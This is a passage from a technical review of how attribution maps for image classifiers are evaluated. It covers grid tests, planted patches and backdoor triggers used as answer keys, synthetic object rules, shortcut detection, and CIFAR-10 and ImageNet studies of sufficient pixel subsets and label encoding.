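Grad-CAM highlighted the second photograph as well. To see why, suppose the last convolutional layer contains a single grid A that detects dog faces, with a value of 1 in the two dog cells and 0 in the other two. The top-left score has a gradient of 1 for the top-left value and 0 for the other three, because they aren't connected to it. Grad-CAM averages these gradients into one weight, ¼, and applies it to the whole grid:

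Grad-CAM = ¼ × (1, 0, 0, 1) = (¼, 0, 0, ¼)

Half of the attribution lands on a photograph that can't have affected the score, so L is 0.5. Layer-CAM, a variant that skips the averaging, gives (1, 0, 0, 0) and also avoided this problem in the experiments.

This failure is partly due to the unusual wiring. An ordinary ResNet-18 averages each grid over the whole picture before its last layer, so the gradient is the same at every position and Grad-CAM loses no information by averaging it. Rao and colleagues accept that typical networks don't look like DiFull, so they added the milder version.

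Gradient×input, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation were all nearly perfect on DiFull because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the score. RISE did badly. It covers random parts of the picture and credits all the visible pixels with the resulting score, so irrelevant pixels get credit whenever they are visible together with relevant ones.

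A good result on DiFull is therefore weak evidence. Guided backpropagation passes, although its maps hardly depend on the last layer. A method that coloured pixels at random within the right cell would also pass because, as Rao and colleagues point out, the test doesn't measure which pixels inside the cell matter. A bad result is much more informative, since highlighting a disconnected photograph is wrong whatever the network uses.

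### Comparing methods at the same layer

On the basic grid test, where the network sees all four photographs, Grad-CAM did well and the gradient methods were close to chance. This comparison is unfair because Grad-CAM normally traces the score back only to the last convolutional layer, while the gradient methods trace it back to the pixels. When Rao and colleagues applied every method at the last convolutional layer, Integrated Gradients and gradient×input did about as well as Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM did badly when they applied it at the input.

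Much of Grad-CAM's advantage thus comes from explaining a much shallower network. A value in the last grid can depend on a large part of the picture, so a bright region in the enlarged Grad-CAM map doesn't prove that the pixels underneath it mattered.

Blurring the gradient maps also closed the gap. This can happen because blurring averages nearby scores, so positive and negative ones cancel. Suppose the positive scores add up to 100 in every cell, while the negative scores add up to −90 in the right cell and −105 in each of the other three. L counts only positive scores, so it is 100/400 = 0.25, which is no better than chance. Averaging the scores within each cell leaves a total of +10 in the right cell and −5 in each of the others, so L becomes 1.

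This result supports blurring better than a higher ROAR score does, because the right answer here doesn't depend on the shape of a mask. But the blur that made Integrated Gradients outperform Grad-CAM on VGG-11 used a window 257 pixels wide on a 448-pixel grid. A map blurred that much can show which photograph mattered, but it can hardly show which part of the photograph did. Blurring gradient×input also didn't consistently improve results on ResNet-18 or on a VGG-11 with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers.

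Rao and colleagues found similar trends on CIFAR-10. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) also reports CIFAR-10 results for VGG-11 on 3×3 grids, where scores were generally lower. Some decline is expected, because an evenly spread map scores 0.11 on nine cells.

### A coloured patch on the dogs

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, planted a shortcut in CIFAR-10. They kept three classes (dog, ship and automobile) and put a coloured square in the lower-right corner of some of the dog training images. They trained a small convolutional network from scratch for each of 17 proportions of dog images with the square, from 0 to 100%. To check whether each network had learned the shortcut, they put the same square on test images of ships.

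As more of the training dogs had the patch, the network classified more of the patched ships as dogs. It still recognised unpatched dogs until nearly all the training dogs had patches. These results are consistent because, if 85% of the dogs have patches, the network still learns what a dog looks like from the other 15%, but no training image shows a ship with a patch.

The maps in this experiment are unusual because they explain training images. Training on an image changes the network's weights, and the change can help or harm the prediction for some test image. Bacha and George measure this with the cosine similarity

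S = cos(∇L(test image), ∇L(training image))

where L is the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) and ∇ is its gradient with respect to the weights. If S is strongly negative, a training step on that image would make the test prediction worse. The map then shows how sensitive S is to each pixel of the training image. For a patched ship, it should highlight the patch on the dogs that misled the network.

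For each share of patched dogs, they took five patched ships, found the ten most harmful training images for each ship, and measured what proportion of the top 10% of pixels fell inside the patch. This proportion rose with the share of patched dogs.

The trend is what a working method should produce, but the measure is hard to interpret on its own. The top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image is 102 pixels. If the patch were 6×6, even a perfect map could have only 36 of them inside it, or 35%, while a random map would have about 3.5% there. Some of the rise may also occur because more of the selected training images are likely to have a patch as patches become more common. Each value comes from only 50 maps.

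Bacha and George also tested their maps on unpatched CIFAR-10 images. They kept 20% of a training image's pixels, filled the rest with the dataset mean, took one training step on this image, and measured how the loss on a test image changed. The loss fell by 0.078 on average when they kept the highest-ranked pixels and rose by 0.083 when they kept random ones. The maps did significantly better than random choice when the network saw up to 60% of the pixels, but scattered random pixels are a weak baseline here too.

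Another of their examples shows why they turned to training images. They put a red square on the sheep in a set of sheep and cow photographs and trained a network on them. The network often classified sheep without the square as cows. A Grad-CAM map of one such mistake highlighted the sheep, the part of the image a user would expect the network to use. The network made the mistake because the square was missing, and a map of the test image can't highlight something that isn't in the image.

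### Whether the network takes up the mark

A mark can predict the label almost perfectly without the network relying mainly on it. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) blended a 10×10 handwritten digit into the upper-left corner of every CIFAR-10 image. In the clean training set, the digit was random. In the skewed set, each image had a 127 in 128 chance of getting the digit assigned to its class. They fine-tuned ImageNet-trained networks on one set or the other, then tested them on images with random digits.

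| Network | Faint digit, clean | Faint digit, skewed | Strong digit, clean | Strong digit, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 1.8% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 11.6% |
| DeiT-Ti | 3.2% | 7.8% | 3.4% | 17.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.1% | 11.3% | 4.3% | 25.3% |
| VGG-11 | 6.9% | 29.2% | 7.2% | 52.4% |

The figures are error rates. A network that looked only at the digit would misclassify about 90% of the images, because a random digit matches the class in one image out of ten. With the strong digit, VGG-11's error rate was more than half that, but ConvNeXt-T still classified 88% of the images correctly. If we marked every ConvNeXt-T map wrong for highlighting the object instead of the digit, many of those judgments would be mistaken. The feature a map should highlight can also differ between images for the same network, since the misleading digit changes only some predictions.

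To force a network to rely on a planted feature, Zhou and colleagues (2022) first reassign labels, which weakens the connection between the original picture and its label. They then add a manipulation that predicts the new label. If the network does better on new images than the original content would allow, it must be using the manipulation. The drawback is that the network no longer does the task people care about.

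Tsoy and Konstantinov mainly studied where in the network the shortcut is. They divided each network into six blocks and trained pairs of networks in parallel, so that some blocks learned from clean images and the others from skewed ones. No single block accounted for the whole effect. Earlier blocks contributed mostly by picking up the digit, and later blocks by no longer using the object.

The last-layer results matter most for attribution maps. The ResNet-18 trained with strong digits had an error rate 21 percentage points higher than that of its clean counterpart. If the last layer learns from clean images while all the other blocks learn from skewed ones, only about a quarter of that gap remains, which works out to an error rate of roughly 9% instead of 25%. The lower blocks still contain most of the information about the object, but a last layer trained on skewed images fails to use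 it.

Tsoy and Konstantinov didn't test any attribution methods, but their result makes the randomisation failures more serious. A method whose maps hardly depend on the last layer, such as guided backpropagation, would give nearly the same map with either last layer, even though one of these networks depends far more on the digit. A method that starts at the last convolutional layer instead leaves out the blocks in which the network learned to pick up the digit.

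### Backdoors as an answer key

A backdoor is a shortcut that an attacker plants in a network. The attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images and gives them all the same false label. The trained network behaves normally except on images that contain the trigger. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) used triggers to test seven attribution methods on ImageNet. The study built 36 backdoored networks from VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet, with triggers that varied in size, position, colour, shape and texture, and used 100 test images.

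They drew a box around the highlighted part of each map and scored it in two main ways. Overlap is the area the box shares with the trigger, divided by the total area the two cover together. Recovery rate is the share of images that the network classifies correctly again after the pixels in the box are replaced with those from the original photograph. Because the original pixels are available, this avoids the usual problem of choosing fill values.

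The table gives the results for VGG-16 with a grey square in the corner.

| Method | Overlap, 20×20 | Recovery, 20×20 | Overlap, 60×60 | Recovery, 60×60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.54 | 73% | 0.27 | 24% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.66 | 88% | 0.28 | 36% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.26 | 63% | 0.22 | 24% |
| Occlusion | 0.44 | 65% | 0.54 | 45% |
| LIME | 0.56 | 98% | 0.43 | 60% |

Recovery rate and overlap can differ sharply. On ResNet-50 with a 20×20 trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM had a recovery rate of 100% but an overlap of only 0.16. A 50×50 box containing the whole trigger would give this overlap (400/2,500 = 0.16), and would remove a good deal of the photograph along with the trigger.

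Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can uncover the entire trigger. LIME had the best recovery rate on 14 of the 18 networks with several triggers. But when those triggers differed in shape and sat in the corner, its overlap was 0.17 or 0.18 on all three types of network, so LIME often found the trigger by highlighting a much larger area.

Explanation methods often had more trouble finding larger triggers, although people see them more easily. On VGG-16, gradient maps of large triggers highlighted only the edges, and restoring the highlighted pixels often left the false label in place. The rest of the trigger was evidently enough to cause the mistake. This is another case of redundancy, and it makes the trigger's known location a less reliable standard for judging maps. If any quarter of a 60×60 square is enough, a map that highlights one quarter isn't clearly wrong, but it still gets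 a lower overlap score.

A high overlap score is also weak evidence that a map shows what the classifier uses, because a grey square pasted onto a photograph has sharp borders that an edge detector would find. Guided backpropagation, whose maps often resemble edge drawings, had the highest overlap of the seven methods for the small corner trigger on VGG-16. A control would be to map the same stamped photographs on a network without the backdoor, where the square should receive little attribution, but the scores come only from backdoored networks.

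### Rules with more than one object

The marks so far all act alone, but Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, test rules in which objects interact. Their images are black, 64×64 pixels, with white objects at random positions. Each image has the letter A, the letter B or no letter, and may also have a 10×10 box, a 4×4 box or both, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. A rule assigns a label to each combination, and a small convolutional network learns the rule. Kim and colleagues then check the network's accuracy on new images of every combination to confirm that changing an irrelevant object doesn't change the prediction.

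Two of the seven rules are simple, such as "label 1 if the large box is present". The other five involve several objects. In one, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter otherwise. A map succeeds if more than half of its attribution falls on the relevant objects.

With the simple rules, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and most forms of LRP succeeded on average, while the gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. Scores fell as more objects appeared in the picture, even though the rule stayed the same. All the methods did worse with the complex rules. Only one variant of LRP succeeded on every combination, and only for one of the five rules. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user could not have told from its maps which rule the network followed.

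These pictures are much easier than CIFAR-10 photographs, and Kim and colleagues regard their results as a rough upper limit on what to expect from real photographs. When they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst score was far below one half, even for the simple rules.

But their answer key is incomplete. Suppose the small box is present and the large one isn't. Under the rule above, the label is 0 because the large box is missing, but the key lists only the small box as relevant. A map can't colour a missing box, just as it couldn't colour the missing square beside the sheep. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect the limits of heat maps in general rather than errors in a particular method.

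*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) consists of computer-generated birds made of separate parts such as beaks, wings and feet. Because the birds are synthetic, researchers can remove a single part much more cleanly than in other removal tests, measure how the network's output changes, and compare that change with the importance an explanation gives the part. They don't have to fix the rule in advance, and the test can show unexpected as well as intended reliance. Like other removal tests, it can still underrate redundant parts.

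### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

In all these experiments the researchers know where the mark is, but a user checking whether a classifier has learned a shortcut usually doesn't know this and has to notice something suspicious in the maps.

In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) show that maps can reveal a planted feature when the user suspects the right one. They trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of a varying share of the zebra photographs. A segmentation program divided each test image into named parts, such as eyes, mane and hooves, and they ranked the parts by their average attribution in maps from a form of LRP. The watermark stood out clearly once 15% of the training zebras had one. Removing the watermarks from the test images lowered accuracy by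 only 3.6 percentage points when 25% of the training zebras had one, but by 50 points when all of them did, because the network then called every zebra without a watermark a horse.

This experiment has the control that the backdoor test lacked. The test images and their watermarks stay the same while the training set changes, so the rise in rank can't be due only to the watermark's sharp edges. The early warning is also compatible with the stable accuracy, because the stripes and the watermark both identify zebras. A more direct check would be to put watermarks on horses, as Bacha and George put patches on ships, and see whether the network classifies them as zebras.

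But the table had a row for the watermark only because Hinns and Martens had put "watermark" on the list of parts the segmentation program searched for.

Maps have also exposed a shortcut that wasn't planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) found that a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs in its training set. The paper's method, SpRAy, sorts maps into clusters so that a person can inspect a few typical maps instead of thousands, without having to name possible shortcuts beforehand. According to Hinns and Martens, SpRAy tends to group maps by position, so it would probably split a watermark that moves between corners into several clusters. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that SpRAy struggled with complex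 features and with groups of very unequal size. Unequal groups are typical of strong shortcuts, because very few images show the class without the mark.

The most direct test of whether maps reveal unknown shortcuts comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), several of whom also worked on the randomisation test. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, they trained pairs of networks, one normal and one that verifiably relied on a planted signal, such as a text tag or a blurred background. They then asked what a user who didn't know about the signal would see. If both networks give similar maps for images without the signal, the user gets no warning. If they give similar maps for images with the signal, the user may suspect the normal network too, which is a false alarm.

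They found that the explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know what the signal was, especially when it wasn't visible as a distinct object, as with blur. Attribution maps also appeared to show reliance on a signal that the normal network didn't use. In the sheep example, a map of an ordinary image would give no warning because the image has no tag to highlight. A user who came across an image with the tag would still have to distinguish a network that uses the tag from one whose map merely highlights the tag's edges.

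Blur is harder still because a correct map may look uninformative. Suppose every ship picture in a training set has a slight blue tint throughout, and the network measures the average colour. Every pixel then contributes equally, so the correct map is evenly coloured. A user would probably conclude that the method had failed, or see a ship in the map's small random variations. Improving the attribution method would not help, because a heat map shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of.

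A patch is close to the ideal case for a heat map because it is compact, has a clear border, looks the same in every image and has nothing to do with the object. A method that can't find it is unlikely to do better on less distinct features, so these tests are good at exposing weak methods. Finding the patch is much weaker evidence that a method will work on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which may depend on texture, colour or a few scattered pixels that no person would recognise as part of a ship.

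## CIFAR-10 networks that need only five percent of the pixels

Researchers can also search for the pixels a network needs without planting a feature. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) blanked out CIFAR-10 photographs one pixel at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence, to find how few pixels would keep it 99% confident. About 25 of the 1,024 pixels were enough, and they looked like random specks.

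They call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image where a person would see nothing related to that class. If they are right, a correct attribution map of a CIFAR-10 network might look wrong to a person.

### How the search works

A sufficient pixel subset is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the classifier's confidence above a chosen threshold when all others are blanked. Let f be the probability of the class that the network predicts for the full image, let τ be the threshold, and let x_S be the image with only the pixels in S left and the dataset's mean colour everywhere else. Then S is sufficient if

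f(x_S) ≥ τ

Nobody can try every possible set, so Carter and colleagues use a procedure called backward selection:

1. Start with the full image.
2. Blank each remaining pixel in turn, record the network's confidence, and put the pixel back.
3. Permanently blank the pixel whose absence left the confidence highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the whole image is blank.
5. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the confidence reaches τ.

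Suppose a network adds up the evidence from four pixels (+4 from A, +2 from B, +0.5 from C and −1 from D) and converts the total t into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

| Pixels left | Total | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5.5 | 0.9959 |
| A, B, C | 6.5 | 0.9985 |
| A, B | 6 | 0.9975 |
| A | 4 | 0.9820 |
| None | 0 | 0.5000 |

With a threshold of 0.99, A alone isn't enough, but A and B together are. The network is also more confident when it sees only those two pixels than when it sees the full image, because the search removes evidence against the class first. Average confidence also rose on CIFAR-10 when Carter and colleagues kept 5% of the pixels in each test image, by between 0.012 and 0.035 depending on the network.

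For a CIFAR-10 image, the procedure needs about 525,000 passes through the network (1,024 + 1,023 + 1,022 and so on), which take 30 to 60 seconds. It selects one pixel at a time and never revisits a choice, so it may miss a smaller set. An image may also have several sufficient subsets. With the two-eye detector, backward selection would return one eye, and which one would depend only on how the program breaks ties.

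### 51 pixels

For the main experiment, Carter and colleagues kept only 5% of the pixels in every training and test image, about 51 pixels, choosing the ones that backward selection would remove last. They always selected pixels for the class the network predicted, even if the prediction was wrong, so that the true labels of the test images couldn't influence the selection. They did this with three types of network: ResNet20 (0.27 million adjustable numbers), ResNet18 (11.2 million) and VGG16 (14.7 million). They then trained new networks on the sparse images alone.

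| Test accuracy | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, full images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Original network, selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Original network, random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| New network, selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| New network, random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The original ResNet18 was almost as accurate with 51 selected pixels as with the full image, but no better than guessing with 51 random pixels. Carter and colleagues give more weight to the last two rows, because neural networks are often overconfident and the original network's confidence in the selected pixels could have been a quirk of that network. New networks also learned to classify images from the selected pixels, and were far more accurate with them than with random ones. Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical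 regularities of CIFAR-10, which carry over from the training images to the test images.

They also checked the effect of overconfidence by rescaling each network's confidence to match its accuracy more closely. ResNet18's average sufficient subset then grew from 2.5% to only 3.5% of the image. VGG16's grew from 2.2% to 8.3%, but only 23 of the 10,000 test images still reached 99% confidence, so that average is weak evidence.

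Carter and colleagues tested whether people could recognise images from the pixels. They showed four volunteers 100 test images that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. The volunteers saw 5% of the pixels first, then 30%, then 50%, and picked one of the ten classes each time. On average, they got 19.2% correct with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30%, and 68.2% with 50%. People get about 94% on intact CIFAR-10 images, and guessing gives 10%. The volunteers probably used colour to beat chance on the sparsest images, since a few blue pixels suggest a ship, an aeroplane or a bird.

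This is a small test, and the volunteers had no practice with sparse images. A more serious problem is that other neural networks classified these images poorly too. When Carter and colleagues took the 5% subsets selected using one ResNet18 and gave them to another ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, its accuracy was 25.8%. A ResNet20 got 29.2% and a VGG16 got 27.5%. The networks were tested on the whole test set and the volunteers on only 100 easy images, so the comparison is rough, but the second ResNet18's accuracy was much closer to the volunteers' than to the first ResNet18's. Without further training, only the network used to select the pixels classified them accurately, so it would be misleading to describe them as a signal that neural networks can use and people can't.

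### The same search on ImageNet

An ImageNet picture at 299×299 has 89,401 pixels, and backward selection would need about 4 billion passes for each one. Carter and colleagues therefore developed a faster version that relies on gradients. Let Mᵢ be 0 if pixel i is visible and 1 if it is blank. The rate at which confidence changes as pixel i fades out is

∂f/∂Mᵢ = −xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

where the derivative on the right is taken at the partly blanked image. This is the gradient×input score with its sign reversed. The fast version blanks the 100 pixels with the lowest gradient×input, recalculates, and continues. It is only an estimate of what each removal will do, but the program checks the final subset on the network, so that subset really is sufficient.

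Inception v3, the network from Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests, needed 9.1% of the image on average to stay 90% confident. The share ranged from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40% for English foxhounds. In a picture of a pizza, the selected pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

The retraining result is weaker than on CIFAR-10. New Inception v3 networks reached 71.4% accuracy on the selected 10% of pixels and 64.5% on a random 10%, against 77.2% for the original network on full images. Selecting the pixels thus raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points, compared with 44 for the ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Top-five accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the network's top five, was slightly higher on random pixels (85.4%) than on selected ones (83.7%).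 This may be because the search removes evidence for every class except the predicted one, so if that prediction is wrong, little evidence is left to place the true class among the top five.

### Which pixels survive depends on the search

Carter and colleagues found that the selected ImageNet pixels were concentrated along the image borders, which they took to mean that Inception v3 relies heavily on backgrounds. But when they ran the fast version of the procedure on CIFAR-10, blanking one pixel at a time, it also favoured the borders, although the original procedure hadn't done so for the same ResNet18. The network and images were identical, so the difference came from the search. The search may also explain the concentration at the borders in ImageNet, but the original procedure is too slow to run there for comparison.

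The original procedure produced a false pattern for ResNet20, in which the selected pixels were concentrated along the bottom edge of the images. Carter and colleagues suspected that ties were the cause. When a network is almost completely confident, blanking any of several hundred pixels may leave exactly the same confidence, and a program that always takes the first pixel on its list would clear the image from the top down. They added just enough random noise to the confidences to break ties and ran the search three times on 1,000 images. The selected pixels moved towards the centre.

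They reply that every subset has been checked on the network, so each map accurately shows what is sufficient, whichever procedure found it. They add that both procedures produce subsets that people can't interpret. This is a good answer to the charge that the subsets are wrong. But if one way of breaking ties yields a sufficient subset at the bottom edge and another yields one in the centre, neither can be *the* part of the image that the network uses.

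### Ensembles and input dropout

People recognised more images when they saw more pixels, so Carter and colleagues treat larger sufficient subsets as a sign of less overinterpretation. By this measure, two changes to the network reduced overinterpretation.

An ensemble that averaged the outputs of five ResNet18s had larger sufficient subsets than its members. It was also 96.1% accurate, about a point better than one ResNet18 alone. Carter and colleagues suggest that the subsets are larger because each member responds to a different signal, and the ensemble becomes confident only when several of these signals are present.

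The other remedy was input dropout, which blanks a random fifth of the pixels in every image, in both training and testing. It lowered the ResNet18's accuracy on the original test set from 95.2% to 94.2%, but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with noise, blur and other damage. The sufficient subsets also grew. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small worst-case changes, didn't prevent the problem in the one network tested.

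A larger subset doesn't necessarily mean that the network uses more sensible features. The search tries to find a nearly blank image that the network still classifies confidently, and such an image is harder to find for an ensemble of five networks or a network trained on images with blank pixels. Ensembling and input dropout could therefore enlarge the subsets without changing how the network processes an intact photograph. The gain on CIFAR-10-C is better evidence that input dropout has some benefit, because that gain doesn't depend on how the subsets are interpreted.

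Carter and colleagues also found that correctly classified images had larger sufficient subsets than misclassified ones at every threshold they tried. They had expected the misclassified images to need more pixels, because the networks were less confident about them. They take this as a sign that small, meaningless subsets lead to mistakes on real images.

### Should a faithful map look like nonsense?

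Carter and colleagues argue that a network could rely entirely on specks that mean nothing to people, and that a faithful map of that network would have to show them. A method designed to give results that people find reasonable would hide the specks, so its users would believe that the network worked as intended.

The conditional part of this argument is sound. It restates Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness and adds a possible real example.

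The experiments show that 51 pixels are enough when the other 973 are blank, but they don't show that the network uses those 51 pixels when it classifies the whole photograph. Blanking pixels can create signals that are absent from the original. Suppose a filter in the network's first layer subtracts the average of the eight surrounding pixels from the pixel in the middle. In a patch of even blue sky, where every pixel has the value 0.8, the filter's output is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. If we blank the eight neighbours by setting them to the mean colour, 0, the output becomes 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, although the middle pixel hasn't changed. If a later layer treats this signal as evidence for "ship", the middle pixel will help keep the network confident in the sparse image, even though it contributed nothing through this filter in the original.

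Carter and colleagues distinguish their subsets from adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The subsets, they argue, consist of unmodified pixels from real photographs. But the search overwrote the other 95% of each image, and it chose which pixels to overwrite by checking the network's confidence at every step. A network can respond strongly to the blank areas themselves, as the flatworm classified as a crossword puzzle showed.

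A more direct test would keep the rest of the photograph. An experimenter could change only the 51 pixels selected from a photograph of a ship and see whether the network still classified it as a ship, or copy those pixels into a photograph of a frog. If the network relied on these pixels in ordinary pictures, its answer should change in both cases. If changing them in the ship photograph had no effect, other pixels might carry the same information, but the selected pixels would at least not be necessary.

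### Pixels that carry the prediction

The retraining experiment shows that the selected pixels are informative even to networks that had no part in selecting them. This is supposed to close this gap, but the choice of pixels is itself a source of information. There are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 51 pixels from 1,024, so the choice could carry up to 288 bits, and naming one of ten classes takes only 3.3 bits.

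Rong and colleagues showed that a new network can learn classes from the shape of a mask. Here the colours of the kept pixels could also reveal the class. In a photograph with both blue and brown pixels, the original network might keep the blue ones if it predicts "ship" and the brown ones if it predicts "deer". A new network could then recognise the class from the average colour of the remaining pixels. Every pixel would be real, but the new network's accuracy would come mostly from the original network's choice of pixels, made after seeing the full image.

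*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines methods that train two networks together. The selector receives the whole image and picks a few pixels, and the predictor predicts the class from those pixels alone. With a method called L2X, the selector kept a single pixel of each MNIST digit and the predictor was right 96.0% of the time. One pixel of a handwritten digit contains almost no information about which digit it is, so the selector had evidently recognised the digit itself and encoded the answer in the position of the pixel it chose.

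To detect when the positions of the selected pixels encode the class, Jethani and colleagues train a separate network, EVAL-X, on images with a random half of the pixels missing, and then give it the selected pixels. EVAL-X was trained only on random selections, so it can't have learned to infer the class from the positions. Its accuracy was 11.4% on the single pixels from L2X and 86.7% on pixels from REAL-X, their own method, which also trains its predictor on random selections. They warn that a network retrained on the selected pixels, as in ROAR, can learn to infer the class from their positions.

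Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define encoding in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. A selection of pixels encodes the label if knowing which pixels were selected gives information about the label beyond what their values give. In one of their examples, three pixels, a, b and c, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If c is 1, the label equals a nine times out of ten, and if c is 0, it equals b nine times out of ten. An explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and never shows c.

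A new network trained on these explanations can reach 90% accuracy by repeating the value it is given. Someone who knows the value of a, but not that it was selected, can predict the label with only 70% accuracy. Half the time c is 1 and a matches the label with probability 0.9, and half the time c is 0 and a matches it only by chance, which gives ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7. The other 20 points come from the selection. A reader of the explanation would believe that one pixel was enough for 90% accuracy, even though c determined which pixel was shown.

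Neither of these papers tested backward selection, which differs from L2X in that nobody trained it to communicate with a second network. So it is an inference, and not an established result, that Carter and colleagues' subsets carry the original network's prediction. But one of their own experiments supports it. They trained each type of network on subsets that another type had selected:

| Network that selected the pixels | Its own accuracy on them | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
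|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Carter and colleagues read this as evidence that the subsets contain valid signals regardless of architecture. But accuracy depends almost entirely on which network selected the pixels. A ResNet20 trained on full photographs gets 92.5%, while one given only the 5% of pixels selected by a ResNet18 gets 94.9%. A ResNet18 gets 95.2% on full photographs but 92.5% when a ResNet20 selected the pixels. We would expect this if the new networks were mostly reproducing the selecting network's predictions, including its mistakes.

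Removing distracting pixels would reveal the ResNet18's prediction, because which pixels are distracting depends on what the picture shows. This would be true even if the removal only made the picture easier for a smaller network to classify.

Encoding would also explain why the subsets transfer so badly. A second ResNet18 trained only on full photographs could not have learned the code, so it does poorly, while a network trained on thousands of the sparse images learns it easily. Carter and colleagues' explanation is that CIFAR-10 contains many alternative signals and each network happens to learn its own. This explains the poor transfer equally well, but it explains less easily why the ResNet20 improved when it lost 95% of the pixels, because the full photographs already contained all the ResNet18's signals.

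Much of the material for a proper test already exists, because the networks that Carter and colleagues trained on random 5% subsets of pixels are close to what EVAL-X requires. If such a network classified images much more accurately from the selected pixels than from random ones, the selected pixels would be informative in themselves. If it did no better, the information would have to come from the selection. Carter and colleagues report the network's accuracy on random subsets (about 50%) and on full images, but not on the selected subsets. The full-image results don't help much because, as they rightly point out, an intact photograph is a very strange input for a network trained on only 5% of each image's pixels. The results also differ between architectures. ResNet18s trained on selected pixels got 20.9% on full images and those trained on random pixels got 26.1%, while for VGG16 the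 order was reversed, at 41.6% and 25.7%.

### Newer networks

Carter and colleagues also tried a vision transformer on ImageNet and found similar specks, but they show only a few examples. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared 15 ImageNet networks of five types, including large recent ones, on 1,000 images. Its search program, ReX, divides the picture into four parts, blanks them in every combination, subdivides the parts that preserve the prediction, and repeats this from different starting divisions. It then ranks the pixels and adds them to a blank image until the network's top prediction is the original one, at any level of confidence.

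The average subset ranged from 5% of the image for one of the ConvNeXt networks to 25% for an Inception network. EVA Giant, a transformer with a billion adjustable numbers, needed 5.4%. The effect has therefore persisted in larger and better networks, and the large ones in this comparison generally needed fewer pixels. It is unclear what such small subsets mean. Kelly and colleagues suggest that they may be a sign of overfitting, but also that they show how well a network copes with mostly blank images. Under the second interpretation a small subset is a strength, whereas Carter and colleagues treat it as a flaw.

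The size of the subset also depends on the search method. For Inception v3, ReX needed 23.9% of the image to preserve the top prediction, while Carter and colleagues' gradient version needed only 9.1% to preserve 90% confidence, a harder task. They used different images, and only ones the network was confident about, but a search that can pick out single pixels will find smaller sets than one that works with blocks. The locations also differ. According to Kelly and colleagues, ReX subsets nearly always lie on the object or overlap it, so they look much less like nonsense than border pixels do.

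Kelly and colleagues found that misclassified images needed slightly larger subsets of pixels than correctly classified ones, by about 2.6% of the image, whereas Carter and colleagues found that they needed smaller subsets. The studies' different thresholds may explain the disagreement, but so far the size of a subset isn't a reliable sign that a prediction is wrong.

Two studies found that the pixels sufficient for one network often differ from those sufficient for another. Kelly and colleagues measured the overlap between two subsets as twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of their sizes, which gives 1 for identical sets and 0 for separate ones. The average overlap between the best networks of each type ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) used another method, which adjusts a soft mask until the output is preserved. A vision transformer and a small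 ConvNeXt often had different sufficient regions, although the masks preserved their outputs about equally well. Since each subset is sufficient for a specific network, an explanation of one classifier can't be used to explain another, even if both give the same answer.

Two networks can also need nearly the same pixels but classify an image differently. In one of Kelly and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a living room, a ConvNeXt and an EVA network needed pixel subsets of similar size in almost the same place. The ConvNeXt classified the picture as a television and the EVA network classified it as a home theatre.

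## Gradient maps that look clearer after adversarial training

The input gradient of an ordinary network often looks like static. After adversarial training it often looks like the object, an effect that *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) credits Tsipras and colleagues with noticing first. Adversarial training minimises the average, over all training images x with labels y, of the loss L after the worst small change δ:

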